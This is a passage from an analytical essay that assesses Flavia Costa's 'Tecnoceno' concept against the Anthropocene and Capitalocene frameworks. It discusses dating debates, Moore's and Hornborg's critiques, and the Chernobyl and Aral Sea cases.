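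Zalasiewicz and his co-authors, all members of the working group, describe questions of cause and blame as secondary from the planet's point of view. They focus on what has changed, regardless of whether a meteorite, a volcano or people changed it. They add that the forces behind the Anthropocene are social and political, and that understanding them will take researchers from many fields. Their date is therefore consistent with Costa's explanation but does not support it over any other.

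The Argentine researchers Briones, Lanata and Monjeau (2019) think the argument over dates should concentrate on effects. In *El futuro del Antropoceno*, they compare the search for a starting date to driving forward while looking in the rear-view mirror. They want researchers to identify the points beyond which damage becomes irreversible, so that people can act in time. On their approach, 1950 can be a sensible date even if nobody agrees on the cause. Costa needs to identify the cause correctly, because she wants the epoch's name to show people where to intervene.

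Costa would have a better case if she put petrochemicals first instead of nuclear energy. Oil fuelled the spread of the private car. Almost all the plastic waste in recent sediments dates from after the middle of the century. The Haber-Bosch process for making nitrogen fertiliser dates from the early 1900s and now mostly uses natural gas. Largely because of fertiliser, the amount of reactive nitrogen at the Earth's surface has doubled in about seventy years. These technologies grew at the right time and on a large enough scale, and they did much of the damage themselves, so Costa could emphasise them and still keep both her date and the word Tecnoceno.

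### The telegraph came too early

Costa's date is also hard to reconcile with what she says about infocommunication technologies. In her 2025 essay she writes that they have been a fundamental part of the infrastructure behind the jump in scale "from the nineteenth century onwards". A working telegraph cable has linked Europe and North America since 1866. If such technologies made the jump possible, one could ask why she does not date the epoch from their arrival.

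Costa could reply that the conditions for a change often exist long before the change itself. The Tecnoceno begins when humanity acts on the whole Earth System, and the telegraph did not do that. This answer is reasonable, but it does not distinguish the telegraph from the steam engine, which also prepared the way for the Great Acceleration.

The later history of these technologies does not support a date of 1950 either. Most of what Costa says they made possible, including just-in-time production, online platforms and generative AI, became important decades later. The *Supplementary Materials for the Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) describe a new version of the Great Acceleration graphs, which runs to 2024 and includes the number of transistors on a microprocessor. That series starts with the first transistor in 1947, close to Costa's date, but the first commercial microprocessor appeared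 only in 1971, twenty years into the acceleration.

Telephones, radio and the telegraph surely helped companies run oil fields, shipping lines and banks across several continents. Growth after 1950 would plausibly have been slower without them. Costa does not try to show how much slower, so this part of her argument remains a reasonable suggestion.

### Costa's reply to the rejection

Santorcuato asked Costa whether the geologists' decision limited the use of the idea. Because geology is not her field, she answered briefly that researchers in the social sciences and humanities do not depend on the decision. She thinks they already have strong enough evidence of lasting change. The union more or less agrees, since it calls the Anthropocene an "invaluable descriptor" in its statement and expects people to keep using the term informally.

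Costa also distinguishes a term from a concept. A new term draws attention to something people had not clearly identified before. It becomes a concept only after many steps and tests, which she thinks the Anthropocene is still going through. Geologists are sometimes slow to decide, and they argued for about fifty years over the start of the Quaternary, the period that includes the last ice ages, before moving it from 1.8 to 2.6 million years ago.

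Costa goes too far in treating the 2019 and 2024 votes as equally provisional, since the first was a recommendation and the second was a decision that the higher bodies confirmed. She cites an article by Zalasiewicz and others, which she dates to May 2024, as proof that the experts were appealing. The subcommission's publication list places the article in 2023, before the 2024 vote.

Her reply is also in some tension with her case for the word Tecnoceno. Both in this conversation and in the 2025 essay, the first advantage she claims for the word is that it agrees with the working group's chronology. If the geologists' ruling does not matter, their agreement cannot count for much either. She would do better to rely on the work of Steffen's team, which does not need a formal boundary. She would still have to answer the geologists who think that humans began transforming the planet much earlier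 and did so gradually, because they object to the date itself.

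## How the Tecnoceno differs from the Anthropocene and the Capitalocene

Like the geologists who objected to a start in 1950, the American historian Jason Moore thinks the present crisis began centuries earlier. He blames capitalism for it and calls the epoch the Capitalocene. Costa accepts much of his account but keeps her own name. The two names and "Anthropocene" refer to largely the same damage, but they differ on four points:

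| | Anthropocene | Capitalocene | Tecnoceno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | Humanity as a species | Capitalism, as a system of power, profit and work | Humanity, by means of high-risk technologies |
| When it starts | Around 1800 (Crutzen and Stoermer) or 1950 (the working group) | After about 1450 | Around 1950 |
| What counts as evidence | Sediments, gases and long-term trends | Histories of conquest, property, labour and land | The geologists' evidence, with studies of infrastructure and accidents |
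| Where to intervene | Emissions, land use and other pressures on the Earth System | Ownership and the organisation of work | The design, regulation and use of technologies |

### The objection to "Anthropocene"

Moore (2017), in *The Capitalocene, Part I*, objects to treating humanity "as an undifferentiated whole". In his view, researchers on the Anthropocene start from the damage, such as carbon in the air or species loss, and then name humanity as the cause. They explain the link with broad categories such as industrialisation, urban growth and population, which leave out class, empire and slavery and so hide who gave the orders and who did the work. The rich and powerful cause the trouble, he writes, and "then tell us we're all to blame".

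Emissions figures support him on responsibility. In *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg reported that the advanced capitalist countries had less than a fifth of the world's people in 2008 but had produced nearly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. In 2015, Steffen's team responded to this kind of criticism by showing rich and poor countries separately in some of its graphs.

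The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty still thinks that the species matters. In *El Antropoceno como diagnóstico y paradigma*, the Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa (2019) reports his argument that if every country had become prosperous under socialism, the world would be fairer, but its ecological footprint would be even larger. This is a good reason to doubt that equality alone would protect the climate. However, Moore's complaint is about who caused the warming that has already happened, which a thought experiment cannot establish.

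### The Capitalocene in Moore and Svampa

Moore credits the word "Capitalocene" to Malm, who used it in 2009 as a graduate student, but Moore has done the most to develop the idea. He argues that capitalism has always depended on what he calls Cheap Nature, in two senses of "cheap". Businesses and empires kept down the price of food, energy, raw materials and work, and they treated those who supplied them as unworthy of respect. Colonisers classed indigenous peoples, enslaved Africans and most women as closer to nature than to society, which made it easier to take their land or labour for little or nothing.

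Moore dates the start of this to the era of Columbus. He says landscapes changed more after 1450 than at any time since the rise of farming and the first cities. Some of his evidence comes from England, where coal mining was already growing fast by the 1530s and landlords held two-thirds of the arable land by 1700. He agrees that environmental change sped up after 1850 and especially after 1945, but thinks nobody can explain the acceleration without the patterns of power and profit set up four centuries earlier.

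There is much less evidence for an early effect on the whole planet. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had not risen noticeably by 1750, three hundred years after Moore's starting point. The best-known early trace is a dip of several parts per million around 1610. The geographers Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin link it to forest growing back over fields in the Americas after some fifty million people died following the European conquest. Other researchers dispute how much of the dip this explains.

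Moore sets the geologists' debate aside and dates the social order that led to the crisis, while Costa dates the moment when the effects reached the Earth System. A reader could accept both dates. Looking for origins is a problem because there is always an earlier one. San Román and Molinero-Gerbeau (2025), in *¿Antropoceno, Capitaloceno u Occidentaloceno?*, accept 1492 as the material turning point but trace the underlying idea of a lifeless nature to Greece in the fifth century BC. They therefore propose another name, the Occidentalocene.

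Costa lists Svampa with Moore as a proponent of the Capitalocene, but in her 2019 article Svampa attributes that word to Moore and keeps "Anthropocene" as the name of a diagnosis. She agrees with him about the cause and adds an account of how it works in Latin America today. Her key term is "neoextractivism", the push to open more land in poorer countries for export commodities. Her examples of the wider damage include soya and oil-palm plantations and large dams. There are more than 45,000 large dams worldwide, and they have displaced an estimated 40 to 80 million people, over a million of them in Brazil.

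The two approaches lead to different questions about dams. Svampa asks who loses their home and who gets the electricity, while someone following Costa would first ask what happens if the dam fails. Svampa looks for remedies in indigenous movements and in what she calls popular feminisms. In *Izquierdas y ecologismo*, she criticises the left for having long put the conflict between capital and labour ahead of the one between capital and nature.

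The American theorist Donna Haraway uses the related name Plantationocene to stress that the conquest of the Americas, with its slave labour and single-crop plantations, prepared the way for industry.

### Costa's four merits

In her conversation with Santorcuato in 2024, Costa claimed three advantages for the Tecnoceno. Her 2025 essay lists four:

1. It agrees with the chronology of the Anthropocene Working Group.
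2. It combines environmental and technological questions, and so does not centre on human beings alone.
3. It identifies a field in which people can act to change the course of events.
4. It is the only perspective that includes infocommunication technologies.

The first difference has lost much of its force since geologists rejected the Anthropocene Working Group's proposal to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch. The second is new, although Moore does something similar when he treats people, animals, soils and forests as parts of one "web of life". Costa also includes machines and networks in her analysis.

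The third is her best argument. A campaigner or regulator can do more with a list of dangerous technologies than with the word "humanity". The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a good example, though not one of hers. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover without any change in the economic system. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were available. Fossil fuels are a much harder problem because so much of the economy depends on them.

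Moore would instead act on capitalism. In *Capitalocene*, an interview with theAnalysis.news, he says that those responsible for the climate crisis "have names and addresses" and that society should expropriate them. Costa does not object to acting on capitalism. She told Osorio and colleagues that researchers on the Capitalocene had a lot of work ahead, and wished them success.

That is why she says the names are compatible. She sees Capitalocene and Tecnoceno as more specific versions of the generic "Anthropocene", each identifying an area where people can act. She told Santorcuato that it does not matter at present who is more right, because problems that cross so many fields need several kinds of expertise. She also expects conflict to continue even in a classless society, so she would not rely on the end of capitalism to make dangerous technologies safe.

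This division of labour works well, but it leaves the disagreement about causes unresolved. If the search for profit determines which technologies spread, regulating one of them may only move the damage to another industry or country. Moore is unlikely to accept this division, since he thinks that how people date the crisis affects what they do about it.

### Is it the only perspective to include information technology?

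Costa's fourth claim is wrong as she states it. The Finnish media theorist Jussi Parikka published a short book called *The Anthrobscene* in 2014, seven years before *Tecnoceno*. It is about the physical side of digital media, including the minerals that go into computers and phones and the toxic waste these devices become. Parikka added "obscene" to "Anthropocene" to describe this damage and the exploitation that goes with it.

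Also in 2014, the American geologist Peter Haff described the "technosphere", the worldwide network of technologies that modern life depends on. His definition explicitly includes rapid long-distance communication, along with power generation, transport and bureaucracy. But he is gloomier than Costa. He thinks people are parts of this system and most can do little to influence it. Costa could not accept that view without giving up her third merit.

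The Brazilian semiotician Lucia Santaella also concluded that the acceleration of media was part of the Great Acceleration, in a 2015 article that compared the growth of media since the nineteenth century with the growth in energy use. She recalls the article in *Os mil nomes do Antropoceno* (2025). Even the graphs by Steffen's team, on which Costa relies, include telephone subscriptions.

Costa had put the point more carefully in 2024, when she said that discussions of the Anthropocene "rarely" include these technologies. That is a fair description of the best-known authors' work. Moore's account focuses on land, labour and energy, and Haraway's on plantations. Costa differs in emphasis by giving cables, servers and data a central role in the epoch, but this does not make her the first or only author to include them.

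### Who owns the technology?

Moore accuses writers on the Anthropocene of "techno-determinist vistas", meaning that they explain history as the result of machines. His essay appeared four years before Costa's book, but the charge is an obvious objection to an epoch named after technology. People who blame "technology" can easily forget that companies and governments chose it and could have chosen differently.

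In *Fossil Capital* (2016), his history of the British cotton industry, Malm argues that mill owners switched from water wheels to steam engines in the second quarter of the nineteenth century even though water was still cheaper. With steam they could build in towns, where workers were plentiful and easy to replace. If he is right, the power of the engine does not explain why it spread.

Hornborg goes further, although he uses the word "Technocene" himself. He thinks a machine depends on cheap labour, land and materials from elsewhere as much as on engineering. In a passage on the website Sandpoints, he writes that global technological systems "essentially represent an unequal exchange of embodied labor and land", where "embodied" means used up in making something. He tested the idea on the British cotton trade of 1850. By his calculation, cloth worth £1,000 took less than a hectare of land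 to produce, while the same sum bought raw cotton from more than fifty hectares overseas. Both sides paid the market price, so the accounts did not show the inequality.

Hornborg's theory also differs from most Marxist accounts. In *The World-System and the Earth System* (2020), he wants researchers to measure exchange in physical quantities of labour, land, energy and materials, instead of describing it as "surplus value". On this view, a new machine may be clean and safe for its users but harm a distant mining region. Testing it before release, as Costa recommends for AI, would reveal this harm only if the test covered the whole supply chain.

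Costa can reply that her research places technologies within social relations. Her 2025 agenda includes mapping the political economy of data, algorithms and platforms, and studying the "sacrifice zones" where whole regions live with permanent environmental damage. She told Santorcuato that Latin America still has a neocolonial role, supplying lithium as well as outsourced programmers and AI trainers. Osorio and colleagues put the idea more sharply when introducing their interview with her. They, not Costa, describe the agent as a set of technical conditions within specific social relations of production.

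This is a good defence of her research but not of her definition. In her 2025 definition, "humanity" is still the subject that becomes an agent through certain technologies, so she repeats the fault that she and Moore both find in "Anthropocene". She could correct it by naming the states and companies that developed these technologies and decided how to use them.

### Chernobyl as a hard case

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster fits awkwardly with the idea of the Capitalocene because the Soviet state built and ran the plant, which had no private owners. It fits the Tecnoceno more easily, because a reactor can spread radioactive material across borders whoever owns it. Reactors also melted down at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima in Japan, where private companies ran the plants, so the three cases have nuclear technology in common but not private ownership.

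Costa's concept is less helpful in explaining why Chernobyl was so much worse than Three Mile Island. The American reactor had a strong containment building that held back most of the radioactive material. Soviet planners did not give Chernobyl an equivalent. The authorities also failed to correct known faults and did not announce the accident for almost three days. To explain those decisions, a historian would have to study the Soviet state, its secrecy and its military aims.

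In another essay, *World accumulation and planetary life* (2017), Moore describes capitalism as "a way of organising nature" as well as an economic system. On that view, he could answer that the Soviet Union belonged to a world that capitalism had shaped. It sold oil and bought grain on world markets, competed with the United States in weapons and industrial output, and treated land and rivers as cheap means to growth. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, one of Moore's sources, regarded the Soviet Union as part of the capitalist world-economy.

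The answer is coherent, but if a state that had abolished private ownership of industry still counts as part of capitalism, it is hard to think of an industrial society that would not. "Capitalocene" would then mean little more than "the industrial age". Rivalry between armed states is also much older than capitalism. "Tecnoceno" therefore fits Chernobyl better, though it explains only part of what happened.

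Moore's idea of cheap nature describes the drying of the Aral Sea in Central Asia better than Costa's idea does, even though the Soviet planners responsible were not capitalists. From the 1960s, they diverted the rivers that fed the sea to irrigate cotton, and it lost most of its water. They mainly used canals, which are hardly a high-risk technology in Costa's sense.

### How other authors use the distinction

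In *Del antropoceno al tecnoceno* (2025), the Argentine philosopher Ana Laura Vallejos follows Costa in treating the Capitalocene and the Tecnoceno as "methodological" specifications of the Anthropocene. She dates the start of the Capitalocene to between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, when Europeans came to see nature as outside society, and the start of the Tecnoceno to the atomic age. She finds both terms useful and does not choose between them.

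Vallejos then discusses "algorithmic governmentality", the management of people through data about them. States and companies collect records of what people buy, read and do, and use the resulting profiles to guide policy or sell products. She calls this the Tecnoceno's form of government, but she could discuss this important subject without a new epoch in the Earth's history. Like Costa's book, her article therefore leaves a gap between power over people's behaviour and power over the planet.

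Rodríguez welcomes this wider scope in his review. He writes that the Tecnoceno is a change in how the smallest scales, such as genes and data records, connect with the largest, rather than another name for the ecological crisis. If so, it differs from the Anthropocene in subject as well as in cause. There would then be even less reason to treat the names as rivals, but it would be harder to justify the suffix "-ceno", which is borrowed from geology.

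Santaella lists two dozen rival names, including Tecnoceno and Anthrobscene, and adds her own, the Semiocene. Like Costa, she sees them as aspects of one phenomenon and keeps "Anthropocene" as the common base. She reports that Capitalocene has become widely accepted as a replacement, although some authors find capital too narrow an explanation.

Neither Rodríguez nor Vallejos challenges Costa's choice of name or her date. Both have ties to the institutions where she works, and Rodríguez edited a book with her in 2017. Vallejos quotes without comment a passage from *Tecnoceno* saying that Chernobyl could endanger the life of "half the planet" and that its effects on the ecosystem will last at least as long as humanity has existed. But the worst contamination was in Belarus, Ukraine and western Russia, and much of it came from caesium-137, which decays far too quickly to last that long. Flores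 Campos was more critical of the book, but his complaints about its long lists and thin philosophy do not concern the choice between names. Moore and Hornborg raise more serious objections, though they were not writing about Costa.
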